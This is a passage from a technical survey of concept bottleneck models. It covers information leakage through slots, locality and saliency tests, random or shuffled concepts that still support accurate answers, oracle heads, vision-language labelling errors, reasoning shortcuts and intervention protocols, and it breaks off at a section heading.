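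In a deep network, the last layer projects the features that the earlier layers have computed, and each additional slot adds another direction of projection. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much information the slots can retain, using a dataset with two input features and three concepts, exactly one of which is true of each point. The true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy and the raw features with 99.3%. Sequentially trained slots reached 95.9%, so the encoder had preserved most of the geometry. Accuracy fell to 89.5% when they added a sigmoid to the slots, which distorted the geometry more strongly.

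The concepts were the same in both cases, so the change in accuracy came from the design of the encoder. This undermines a natural way of reading a concept bottleneck model. If a slot named "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, a doctor might conclude that tremors are closely linked to the disease in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that the slot's value may be predictive even when the tremor label is not. (They found that even slots for random, meaningless concepts behave in this way.)

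Rounding also destroys information that belongs in the slot. In another toy dataset, the points with answer 0 come from two clusters that lie on top of each other, one with the concept and one without it. For such a point 0.5 is the right value, as it was for birds with hidden wings. Soft slots gave 99.7% accuracy here and rounded slots 51.9%. A soft value therefore mixes uncertainty about the concept with the position of the input, and the number alone is not enough to separate them.

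### What saliency maps show

The first evidence that slots rely on the wrong part of the picture came from saliency maps, which score each pixel by how strongly it affects an output. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* computed these maps for the slots of bird models. One of its three methods, Integrated Gradients, adds up a slot's sensitivity to each pixel as a baseline image gradually changes into the photograph.

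For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. In all the further examples in the paper's appendix, the models had predicted the displayed concepts correctly, so checking agreement with the labels would not have exposed the problem. The maps were no better for independently trained models, whose encoders are trained without the answer. Encoders can therefore use the wrong evidence without pressure from the task, just as they can include extra content without it.

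These maps cover only a few photographs, and the paper suggests that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept slots. A map also shows how a slot's value changes when a pixel changes slightly, not how it would change if the leg were missing.

### Three tests of locality

A more direct approach is to change the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines the local region of a concept as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it. For "tail colour", this is the pixels that show the tail. A slot respects locality if nothing outside that region affects it. The paper measures this with three metrics, two of which have misleading names because they use "leakage" and "intervention" in unusual senses.

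- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in a slot that anyone can cause by altering the input only outside the concept's local region. For concept j it is max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, taken over all inputs x′ that are identical to x inside the region.
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference between a slot's value on one photograph and its value on any other photograph in the dataset with the same label for that concept.
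- **Locality masking** is the average change in a slot when black pixels cover a region. Covering the concept's own region should change the slot a great deal, and covering the region of an unrelated concept should hardly change it.

The formula for locality intervention does not include the local region. Any minimal slot gets a perfect score of 0, so the slot that predicted black wings from black breasts would too. This metric therefore detects extra content, and only the other two metrics can detect wrong evidence.

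Raman and colleagues measured locality leakage on computer-drawn scenes in which each position holds either a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so one gives no clue to another. All the models had perfect concept accuracy, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 in the networks with seven layers. This means that changes elsewhere in the picture could almost completely reverse a slot's value. An attacker chooses these changes, which can produce images unlike any real photograph. Restricting the size of the changes lowered the scores, but some slightly altered images still had leakage close to 1.

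The masking experiments used CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table gives the average change in a slot's probability.

| Dataset | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
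| COCO | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A label-free model gets its concepts from a language model, and a probabilistic model represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. On CUB, covering a bird's tail changed the "tail colour" prediction barely more than covering an unrelated part. Filling the region with average pixel values instead of black gave a similar result.

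Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic models, partly because these had lower locality leakage on the drawn shapes. The masking results on birds don't support this recommendation. Masking a slot's own part changed the slot by 0.035, and masking another part changed it by 0.034, so the slot is stable but not local.

They also show that impurity scores, which test whether slots reveal other concepts, can miss these failures. As networks got deeper, locality leakage rose steeply, but two published impurity scores stayed about the same and indicated clean slots at every depth.

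### How correlated concepts mislead the encoder

The triangles and squares were independent, but real concepts rarely are. When concepts are correlated, the encoder can learn to predict one from evidence for another, because the concept loss only compares the slot with the label. If black wings and black breasts always occur together, a slot based on the breast has the same loss as one based on the wings, so the loss doesn't steer training toward the wings.

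Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well a predictor can do without looking at a concept at all. Suppose that a model knows some other concepts perfectly and that these provide s cues. A cue is a value of a known concept, such as "black breast", that almost always goes with one value of the target concept. Each cue is wrong at most a fraction α of the time and occurs in at least a fraction β of the images. The predictor goes through the cues in order, follows the first one that occurs, and guesses "absent" if none does. Its error is then at most

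α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The first term covers the cases in which a cue misleads, and the second the cases in which no cue occurs. With ten cues that are each wrong 2% of the time and each occur in 30% of images, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%, so a slot can be right about 95% of the time on a concept whose evidence the encoder never uses. The proof assumes that the cues are independent, which the cues in a bird dataset are not, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

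The standard CUB labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so they reward an encoder for recognising the species and looking up its attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. An encoder that reported what the annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82%, well below the roughly 97% that Koh and colleagues reported, while one that looked up the species' attributes would score 100%.

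Each original annotation came from a single crowdworker, so some of the disagreement is annotation error. But agreement rose only to about 84% when Saralajew and colleagues kept just the annotations that workers marked as definite. Wings and tails are often hidden, and on those photographs a slot that depends on visible wings is penalized, while a slot that tracks the species is not.

To see which parts the slots use, Saralajew and colleagues built an encoder that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, so the location of the evidence is known exactly without a saliency method. When trained on the species-level labels, these encoders used the bird's head as a proxy for concepts about its body, wings and tail. Restricting an encoder to small patches therefore guarantees that its evidence is local, but not that it comes from the right place. The restriction did remove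 a good deal of information about the species. A probe's accuracy in identifying the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% that the best classifier achieved from the original annotations.

### Measuring and training for the right location

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) measure how often concept predictions draw on the right part of a photograph. For each concept in each photograph, they map the regions that influenced the concept's prediction, place a 90-by-90-pixel box around the map's highest point, and check whether the annotated body part lies inside the box. The concept trustworthiness score is the proportion of hits, averaged first over the photographs that contain the concept and then over the concepts.

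Standard concept bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2% across eight image networks, but identified the species correctly 77% to 82% of the time. In one example, the map for "grey forehead" centred on the bird's underside. When Huang and colleagues removed the head from the picture, the predicted probability of "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

They suspected a common design step. The encoder averages its features over the whole image before predicting any concept, which mixes the features of all parts. Their model instead compares each location with a set of learned prototypes and keeps the best match. Additional penalties keep the feature grid aligned with the picture and push concepts about different body parts towards different locations. Its scores ranged from 42.4% to 70.5%, with no loss of species accuracy and no annotated locations in training.

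Part of this gain may come from how the maps were produced, because the older models' maps came from Grad-CAM++, a general saliency method, while the new model supplied its own. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they blacked out the relevant parts. Concept accuracy fell more in their full model than in a version without the added penalties, as expected if the slots depend on those parts.

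*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds the map into the model. A frozen image network produces a grid of features, and a small layer converts the features at each position into one score per concept, which gives a map for every concept. An attention layer then combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the slot values. Training uses the usual answer and concept losses, plus a penalty on grid positions that respond to many concepts at once, which makes the maps sparser.

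Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlines of 18 attributes such as horns and tails. Its concept accuracy was 90.2%, against 85.7% for the best rival. For location, the usual measure is the overlap between map and outline divided by the total area the two cover, and SL-CBM scored 16.2% to the rival's 17.1%. SL-CBM scored higher, 44.6% to 39.3%, when they divided the overlap by the area of the map alone, which ignores how much of the outline the map misses.

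*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) made a broader comparison, on six datasets with annotated regions. On five of them, SL-CBM and the prototype model of Huang and colleagues located concepts less well than every baseline trained with concept labels. The paper's own model, which is trained with the annotated regions, beat the strongest baseline by 8.6 to 42.2 points, but most of this advantage disappeared without the region objectives. This suggests that a developer who wants a slot to use the tail has to train the encoder with the tail's location. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) provides similar guidance through its architecture, which has a fixed route from each concept to its body part.

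The problem persists in newer designs. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of model trained with concept labels and found weak spatial grounding in all of them, even where concept and answer accuracy were high. They avoid masking because covering part of a picture can create artefacts. Instead, they measure the share of a slot's positive saliency that falls inside the annotated region, so their test again depends on saliency methods.

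### Looking at the filters behind a concept

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, study how a slot's evidence is organised inside the encoder, rather than where in the picture it lies. They analyse filters, components of an image network that each respond to one kind of pattern wherever it appears. They average each filter's response over the picture, which gives one number per filter for each photograph, and then proceed as follows.

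1. They correlate every pair of filters across the photographs and cluster filters that rise and fall together into 16 groups. Concept labels play no part in this step.
2. They correlate every filter with every concept label and ignore the sign. The result is the filter's selectivity for that concept.
3. They assign each group to the concept for which its filters have the highest average selectivity. **Group coherence** compares each filter's selectivity for the group's concept with its highest selectivity for any concept, and averages these ratios. It is close to 1 if the filters in a group favour the same concept.
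4. For each concept, they list the relevant filters, normally those with a selectivity above 0.3. **Concept coverage** is the share of these filters that belong to a single group, the one most selective for the concept.

The concept integrity score is the square root of coherence times coverage, so a model needs both to be high to score well. The table shows the results on CUB. The third model is a standard one with an added penalty that makes filters more similar within groups than between them.

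| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.653 | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 |
| Concept embedding | 0.915 | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 |
| Standard with grouping penalty | 0.906 | 0.687 | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 |

The concept embedding model had the highest concept accuracy but the lowest integrity. Its groups were fairly coherent, but the filters relevant to a typical concept were scattered over many groups. The pattern was the same on AwA2, but on CelebA the embedding model scored slightly higher than the standard model on both accuracy and integrity.

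Every entry comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown, and a difference of 0.007 in concept accuracy may be due to chance. The scores also depend on the number of groups. For the model with the grouping penalty, integrity fell from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64. With 112 concepts and only 16 groups, most concepts cannot be the main concept of any group.

Huang, Lai and Yue also acknowledge a deeper limit: integrity, which describes how neatly the encoder's filters are organized, "does not by itself establish" that the filters rely on the intended visual evidence. If birds with black breasts tend to have black wings, a tight group of filters that respond to black breasts will be highly selective for the "black wings" label and will raise the score. Conversely, a slot could draw on filters from several groups and still use only the wings. Their background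 test is consistent with this limit. Masking the background of the CUB photographs reduced concept accuracy by 6.1% in the standard model and by 5.9% in the embedding model, even though the embedding model has much lower integrity.

### When is correlated evidence legitimate?

People often use correlated evidence. A birdwatcher who sees a crow's head above a hedge can correctly say that its tail is black without seeing it. Raman and colleagues deny that such inference is a strength in a concept bottleneck model, because it ties the slot to other features and detaches the explanation from the concept. But they concede that when a tail is hidden, predicting its colour requires other evidence, such as the colour of the chest. Saralajew and colleagues also do not count every gain from information beyond the annotations as a defect.

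A slot named "black tail" can mean that the bird has a black tail or that a black tail is visible in the photograph. Any good evidence can support the first claim, but only the tail itself can support the second. CUB's species-level labels train slots to predict the first, while a user who reads "black tail" as the reason for an answer will usually assume the second. Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness as the lowest achievable concept error on the task's data, a definition that allows a slot to use the whole photograph. A strict locality requirement forbids this, even when the tail is out of sight.

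The two positions disagree only about photographs in which the concept's own evidence is missing or unclear. When the tail is clearly visible, it determines the correct label, and a slot that follows the chest instead is wrong whenever the two conflict. Inference is therefore legitimate when the concept's own evidence is missing or unclear, but not when it overrides clear evidence.

Covering part of the picture cannot distinguish a slot that never uses the tail from one that uses the tail when it is visible and the chest when it is not. If a researcher blacks out the tail, the second slot switches to the chest and its value may hardly change. Masking tests may therefore make some slots look worse than they are. A better test creates a conflict between the cues, for example by giving a black bird a white tail. Alshami and colleagues include a test of this kind, which uses synthetic bird images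 with one attribute swapped for another. It checks whether the slot for the new attribute responds and whether the slot for the old one stops responding.

Even legitimate inference can mislead users if the display does not mark it. When the encoder infers the values for wings, tail and body from the bird's head, a user sees several reasons for the answer "crow" that seem to support one another. All of those reasons depend on the head, so they fail together if a shadow there causes an error.

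## Does a correct answer show that the concepts mean anything?

A correct answer shows only that the slots together give the head enough information to produce it. They can do so even when their names are wrong, as with the swapped slots in the XOR example, or when they have no meaning.

The clearest evidence comes from post-hoc concept bottleneck models. To build one, a developer freezes a trained image network and adds a layer of slots and a head. Each slot is computed from the network's activations (the numbers in one of its last layers), usually as a weighted sum. These activations contain almost all the information the original network used for its answer, so the concepts may contribute nothing to a good answer from the new head.

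### Why random slots can support good answers

If the developer sets the weights at random, each slot holds a random mixture of activations, and labeling it with a name such as "black wings" is arbitrary. With enough slots, the head can still predict the answer well.

This follows from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Suppose we take a set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions and measure each point along K random directions, which gives K numbers per point. If K is large enough, the distance between any two points in the new space, suitably rescaled, is almost the same as the original distance. Each random direction gives a rough estimate of the distance, and the errors average out over many directions. For a given precision, K has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, so going from a thousand points to a million doubles it. Therefore, if the activations for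 crows are separated from those for ravens, they will also be separated in the random slots.

The lemma covers a fixed set of points. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a later version that covers every activation vector the network can produce, provided that these vectors lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions. They then construct a head that gives exactly the original network's answers from random slots. Their construction rests on three assumptions:

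- The activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions. Each activation vector is then a = Uz, where z holds m numbers and U is a fixed matrix.
- The original network computes its class scores linearly from the activations, as Wa.
- The slots are ĉ = σ(Pa), where P is a matrix of random numbers with K rows, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

The head first undoes σ, which leaves Pa = PUz = Mz, where M = PU. Because P is random and K is at least m, the columns of M are almost certainly independent, so the pseudoinverse M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ recovers the hidden numbers z exactly (M⁺Mz = z). Multiplying z by U restores the activations a, and multiplying those by W gives the original scores.

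Suppose that the original network has two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, and that its score for "crow" is 3z₁. Let the "black wings" slot hold 2z₁ + z₂ and the "black bill" slot hold z₁ − z₂. The two slots add up to 3z₁, so a linear head that gives each slot a weight of 1 reproduces the original score. A user would see black wings and a black bill as equal reasons for "crow", although neither slot has anything to do with wings or bills.

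Real activations fit these assumptions only roughly, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested this experimentally. On CIFAR-100, they froze random slots on top of an image network and trained only a sparse linear head. As they added slots, a decoder rebuilt the activations more accurately, and the head's accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. They then compared these models with post-hoc models that had the same number of slots but took real concept names from an annotated image collection, a knowledge graph or a language model. The named concepts did only marginally better than the random slots. Results on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset were similar.

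This shows that answer accuracy would have been about the same if the named slots had been meaningless, though it does not prove that they were.

### Roman law and shuffled labels

Trained slots can be just as meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied models whose encoders learn to predict a vision-language model's similarity scores between photographs and concept names. They replaced the concept lists with random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law. Models with a linear encoder and a linear head still correctly classified more than 85% of the pictures in ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes.

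This happens because two successive matrix multiplications combine into one. If the encoder multiplies the activations a by a matrix A and the head multiplies the result by a matrix B, the whole model computes BAa. With enough varied concepts, training can find a B that brings BA close to the best linear classifier on the activations, whatever the concepts are, so a slot named "jurisprudentes" is as useful as one named "feathers".

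As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the encoder. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 percentage points. They conclude that the non-linear step forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but their result supports a weaker claim. A version of their model reached 82% with relevant concepts, so a loss of 25 points leaves accuracy far above the 1% expected from guessing. Non-linear encoders also leaked information in the parity experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues. Tapli and colleagues call for further checks on whether their final models use information from outside the concept list.

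They also propose a check on the concept list before any training. For each photograph, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and 4.61 (in natural logarithms) if all 100 fit equally well. On ImageNet100 the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-made attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. A developer can use the check to spot an unsuitable list, but it cannot show whether a trained model uses a suitable one.

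*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the concept names but shuffles the concept labels before training, so that each picture gets the labels of another picture chosen at random. A model whose answers depend on what its concepts mean should then score at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. A model with hard slots stayed at or near chance. The label-free model, whose slots hold continuous scores, was almost as accurate as with the true labels. Rounding matters because the pseudoinverse argument needs a function that the head can undo, and no head can undo rounding to 0 or 1.

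### Does it help to use fewer concepts?

The head has to combine many random slots to identify the species, because one random mixture of activations contains little information about it. *VLG-CBM* (2024) therefore controls for the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of slots with a non-zero weight for each class. Researchers can then compare models at the same small number, such as five concepts per class. A head limited to five random mixtures does badly, while five well-chosen concepts may be enough. A short list of reasons is also easier for a user to read.

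The control fails if a single slot can be enough to determine the answer. The model introduced in *VLG-CBM* gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a picture and a phrase and marks where the phrase applies. To save effort, the labelling procedure searches each training picture only for the concepts assigned to that picture's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names with random text but kept these assignments, and the resulting model could still give correct answers from only one or two concepts. If the detector searches for a meaningless phrase only in pictures of crows, every picture labelled with that phrase shows a crow, so the slot learns to detect crows.

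*Concept Flow Models* (2026) imposes a more structural limit by arranging the decisions in a tree and giving each branching point its own concepts. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, this tree was less accurate than a flat model with the same number of concepts, but it still reached 75% on ten classes. Penalising the flat model for using many concepts also lowered its accuracy with random concepts. Both restrictions reduce how much a head can gain from meaningless concepts, but under either one, a correct answer still doesn't show that the concepts mean anything.

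### Replacing the learned head with the true rule

In all these cases the head learned to use whatever the slots contained. Schmalwasser and colleagues prevent this by replacing the learned head with what they call an oracle head, which applies the true rule for deriving classes from concepts. If "red", "striped" and "square" define a class, the oracle head assigns an object to that class when the slots for those concepts indicate that all three are present. As in independent training, the head cannot adapt to the slots' peculiarities, so useful information in the wrong form no longer helps.

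The test needs a task with a known rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset with 36 classes, whose objects differ in shape, colour and texture. The model classified pictures of single objects, but its slots learned their concepts from various sources. In the first four rows of the table, the concept labels were correct and only the type of picture varied. In the last four, the pictures came from the task and the labels varied.

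| How the slots learned their concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different, out-of-domain pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
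| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy carries no information about the slots. The oracle head's accuracy ranges from 100% down to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

The slots in the last row can have 85% concept accuracy without being useful partly because most concepts are absent from any given picture. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of the three attributes, the attributes have between 10 and 13 possible values in total (3 × 3 × 4 gives 10), and each object has exactly three of them. Slots that always output "absent" would therefore match 70% to 77% of the labels, but the oracle head could do no better than chance with them. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural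 photographs, had difficulty detecting concepts in these drawings of geometric shapes.

Rarity explains only part of the gap, since always answering "absent" would score below 85%. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, but if the other eight slots were always "absent", concept accuracy would be only about 76%. Some of those slots must therefore correctly detect their concept in some objects. This helps the oracle head little unless shape, colour and texture are all right for the same object. With ten concepts, 85% accuracy means an average of one and a half wrong slots per picture, and a single wrong slot can change the class.

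CLIP and DINOv3 show the opposite pattern. Their concept accuracy is lower than "always absent" would achieve, yet the oracle head does far better with their slots than with Grounding DINO's. This could be because the oracle head compares the slots' values instead of rounding each one first. If all the colour slots are too high but the correct colour's is the highest, rounding gives several false "present" answers, while comparing the values still finds the right colour. The explanation also fits the slots learned from pictures in which every object had the concept. Only 70% of their rounded values were right, but the oracle head scored 99% with them. For concepts this rare, concept accuracy can rank models in almost the wrong order. The AUC avoids both problems, because it does not depend on a cut-off and "always absent" scores only 0.5.

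Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared each slot's learned direction in activation space with the direction learned from the true labels on the task's own pictures. The out-of-domain slots had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to those directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The slots with randomly wrong labels had a similarity of only 0.02 but were still right 98% of the time. Several directions can separate the same objects, so a low similarity is not evidence of a bad slot.

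### Concepts learned from other pictures

The out-of-domain row shows the first of two causes that Schmalwasser and colleagues identify. Developers rarely have concept labels for their own task, so they train the slots on another labeled dataset. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both datasets, but stripes in an abstract pattern can produce different activations from stripes on a small square. As a result, a slot can be 98% accurate on its training images but 77% accurate on the task.

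A result from the theory of learning across datasets limits the damage:

error on the task ≤ error on the other pictures + ½ × divergence + sampling term + shared error.

The divergence measures how easily a simple classifier can use the activations to tell the two sets of pictures apart. Its estimate is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when the classifier is never wrong. The sampling term shrinks as the number of pictures grows. The shared error is the lowest combined error that any single slot achieves on the two sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this error as negligible because the concept keeps its meaning.

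The divergence is practical to compute because it doesn't require concept labels for the task's own pictures. Across pairs of picture sets in Elements, its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9. In a comparison of CUB with Broden, an annotated collection of photographs, it was above 0.85.

The bound is often useless as a guarantee, though. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, half the divergence is 0.9, so the bound allows the slot to be wrong on 90% of the task's pictures. The shared error may also be too large to ignore, because a concept can keep its meaning even when no single weighted sum of activations detects it in both sets. The estimate is better suited to choosing between two collections than to certifying either one.

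### Systematic errors in the labels

The second cause appears when a vision-language model labels the task's own pictures. Write c for the true label, c̃ for the label that the slot learns from, ĉ for the slot's prediction and aⱼ for one of the activations. With the usual losses, training stops when the average of (ĉ − c̃)aⱼ is zero for every activation, because otherwise a change in the weight on aⱼ would reduce the loss. For the slot to be optimal for the true labels as well, the average of (ĉ − c)aⱼ would have to be zero. That average splits into two parts:

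average of (ĉ − c)aⱼ = average of (ĉ − c̃)aⱼ + average of (c̃ − c)aⱼ.

Training has already brought the first part to zero, so the slot is optimal for the true labels exactly when the second part is also zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this condition error orthogonality. Perfect labels satisfy it, and so do wrong labels whose errors are unrelated to the activations. A labelling model that outputs "boat" whenever it detects water violates it, because its errors correlate with the activations for water and the slot learns to detect water.

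Schmalwasser and colleagues use this condition to explain why random errors in 25% of the labels did so little harm, and they measured almost no correlation between random errors and activations. The explanation cannot hold in general. Flipping a label changes a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1, so the error c̃ − c is either 0 or −1 for objects that have the concept and either 0 or 1 for the others. The error therefore depends on the concept, and on any activation that tracks the concept.

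A simpler reason why random flips do little harm is that they move a slot's values towards 0.5 without pushing any across it or changing their order. A slot that would learn to give the probability p from correct labels learns 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p, when a quarter of the labels are flipped. A certain "yes" becomes 0.75 and a certain "no" becomes 0.25, so both the rounded slots and the oracle head work almost as before. Systematic errors, by contrast, change which objects get the higher values.

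The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with activations, both on Elements and on the first 50 concepts of CUB. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the average correlation to choose between labelling models. On Elements, this ranks Grounding DINO (0.142) first, CLIP (0.152) second and DINOv3 (0.155) third. The oracle head reverses that order, with 4%, 54% and 78% respectively. The average correlation is a poor basis for the choice because the three values are close together and leave out how large the errors are and which concepts they affect.

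Elements is an artificial dataset, which puts a detector trained on photographs at a disadvantage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* made a broader comparison on three datasets with expert labels. It tested three designs that learn from vision-language models: label-free models, the detector-based design of *VLG-CBM*, and LaBo, which feeds CLIP's similarity scores directly to the head. Each design received the experts' list of concepts, so a poor list could not explain poor slots.

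The labels from vision-language models could differ noticeably from the experts' labels, depending on the task. In many cases the concept bottleneck models gave correct answers from low-quality concepts, and answer accuracy and concept quality were not strongly related. In one example from the paper, a model wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male celebrities from female ones. The comparison uses AUC to score concept predictions, with separate tests for leakage and for unwanted mixing between concepts.

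### When the true rule permits the wrong concepts

The oracle head works well on Elements because every combination of shape, colour and texture has its own class. But many rules give several combinations the same answer, so even the true rule can produce right answers from wrong concepts. In the XOR example, the swapped slots and the negated slots would both score 100% with an oracle head.

Research on such reasoning shortcuts deals mostly with neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts the concepts and a fixed logical rule, supplied by the developer, computes the answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian makes the car stop at the right times. Its explanations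 are false, and more training pictures would not correct it, even if they covered every combination of pedestrians and lights. The error becomes dangerous when a developer reuses the concepts with a new rule. For example, if the new rule lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the same network would let it drive on with people in the road.

Whether shortcuts exist depends first on the rule. For two yes-or-no concepts, the rule 2c₁ + c₂ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a model that always answers correctly on all four must have the right concepts. The rule "c₁ or c₂" gives the same answer for three of them, so a model can confuse those three and still answer correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. For example, if the answer is the difference between two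 numbers on a clock face, adding one hour to every reading leaves all the answers unchanged.

In a small arithmetic task from Marconato and colleagues, a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and is trained only on their sum. The training set has two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network can get both sums right by reading the digits correctly, but also by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4.

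In this task, two more training examples eliminate every shortcut without any concept labels. A pair of 5s with the sum 10 forces the network to read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. A 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then determine how it reads the other two digits.

A developer can require that a second network reconstruct the picture from the concepts. This prevents the first network from assigning the same number to two different digits, because the concepts would then not identify which digit to draw. It still allows the shortcut above, which assigns each digit its own wrong number.

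A second task could require the network to state whether the first digit is larger than the second. The shortcut above then fails, because it reads the 3 and the 2 as 1 and 4. Another shortcut, which reads 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1, still gets both tasks right. If the second task is the product instead, a network that swaps 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, still gets both the sum and the product right, although Marconato and colleagues state that the product would be a better second task and would leave only the correct reading. Excluding these swaps as well would require all three tasks, the sum, the comparison and the product.

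**Concept labels.** The most direct solution is to label the digits themselves, as developers do for ordinary concept bottleneck models. In the worst case, however, they have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible encoder can fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong on the others. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. An encoder that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a digit in one pair applies to every other pair.

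*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to reduce the number of concept labels needed. The network averages its internal codes for a handful of labelled examples of each concept and classifies new inputs by the nearest average. If the inputs for each concept form a separate cluster, this excludes as many shortcuts as full labelling does. The method significantly improved results on digits, logical puzzles about drawn shapes, and real driving scenes. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, however, neither prototypes nor full concept labels eliminated all shortcuts on the driving scenes.

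All these results assume that the developer supplies the correct rule. A concept bottleneck model usually learns its head, so it has more ways to be right for the wrong reasons. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a model that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. Without concept labels, the model can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the result is −1, which never occurred in training, and the model gets the answer wrong. In their experiments, several remedies that help when the rule is fixed often failed when the model also had to learn the head.

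A developer without concept labels can still look for shortcuts by training the same model several times and comparing the concepts. This would expose the shortcut in van Krieken and colleagues' XOR network, which reversed the digits in only some training runs. Such disagreement proves that some runs have the wrong concepts, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the runs may have learned the same shortcut.

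## What do interventions show about how the slots are used?

Interventions show how the head responds when a slot's value changes. If replacing the slots' values with correct labels makes the answers worse, the head was usually relying on something in the slots that the labels don't contain. If it makes the answers better, the head can use the labels, but the slots may still carry a lot of other information.

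An intervention test replaces the contents of a model's slots but keeps its head, whereas Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the slots and replaced the head with an oracle head.

### The procedure

Most papers follow the protocol of Koh and colleagues:

1. Measure answer accuracy on the test photographs with the model's own slot values.
2. Choose an order of concepts, usually a random one for each photograph.
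3. Replace the first concept's slot with the value that stands for its true label, even if the model had already predicted that concept correctly, and recompute the answer.
4. Go on to the next concept, leaving the earlier replacements in place, until every slot has a new value.
5. Plot answer accuracy against the number of concepts replaced.

The recorded labels are used in place of the user's input. Because a random order adds noise, researchers often repeat the procedure and average the curves. On CUB they may replace a whole group of related concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the rule for choosing the next concept the policy, and the rule for choosing the value that goes into its slot the strategy.

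### What a falling curve means

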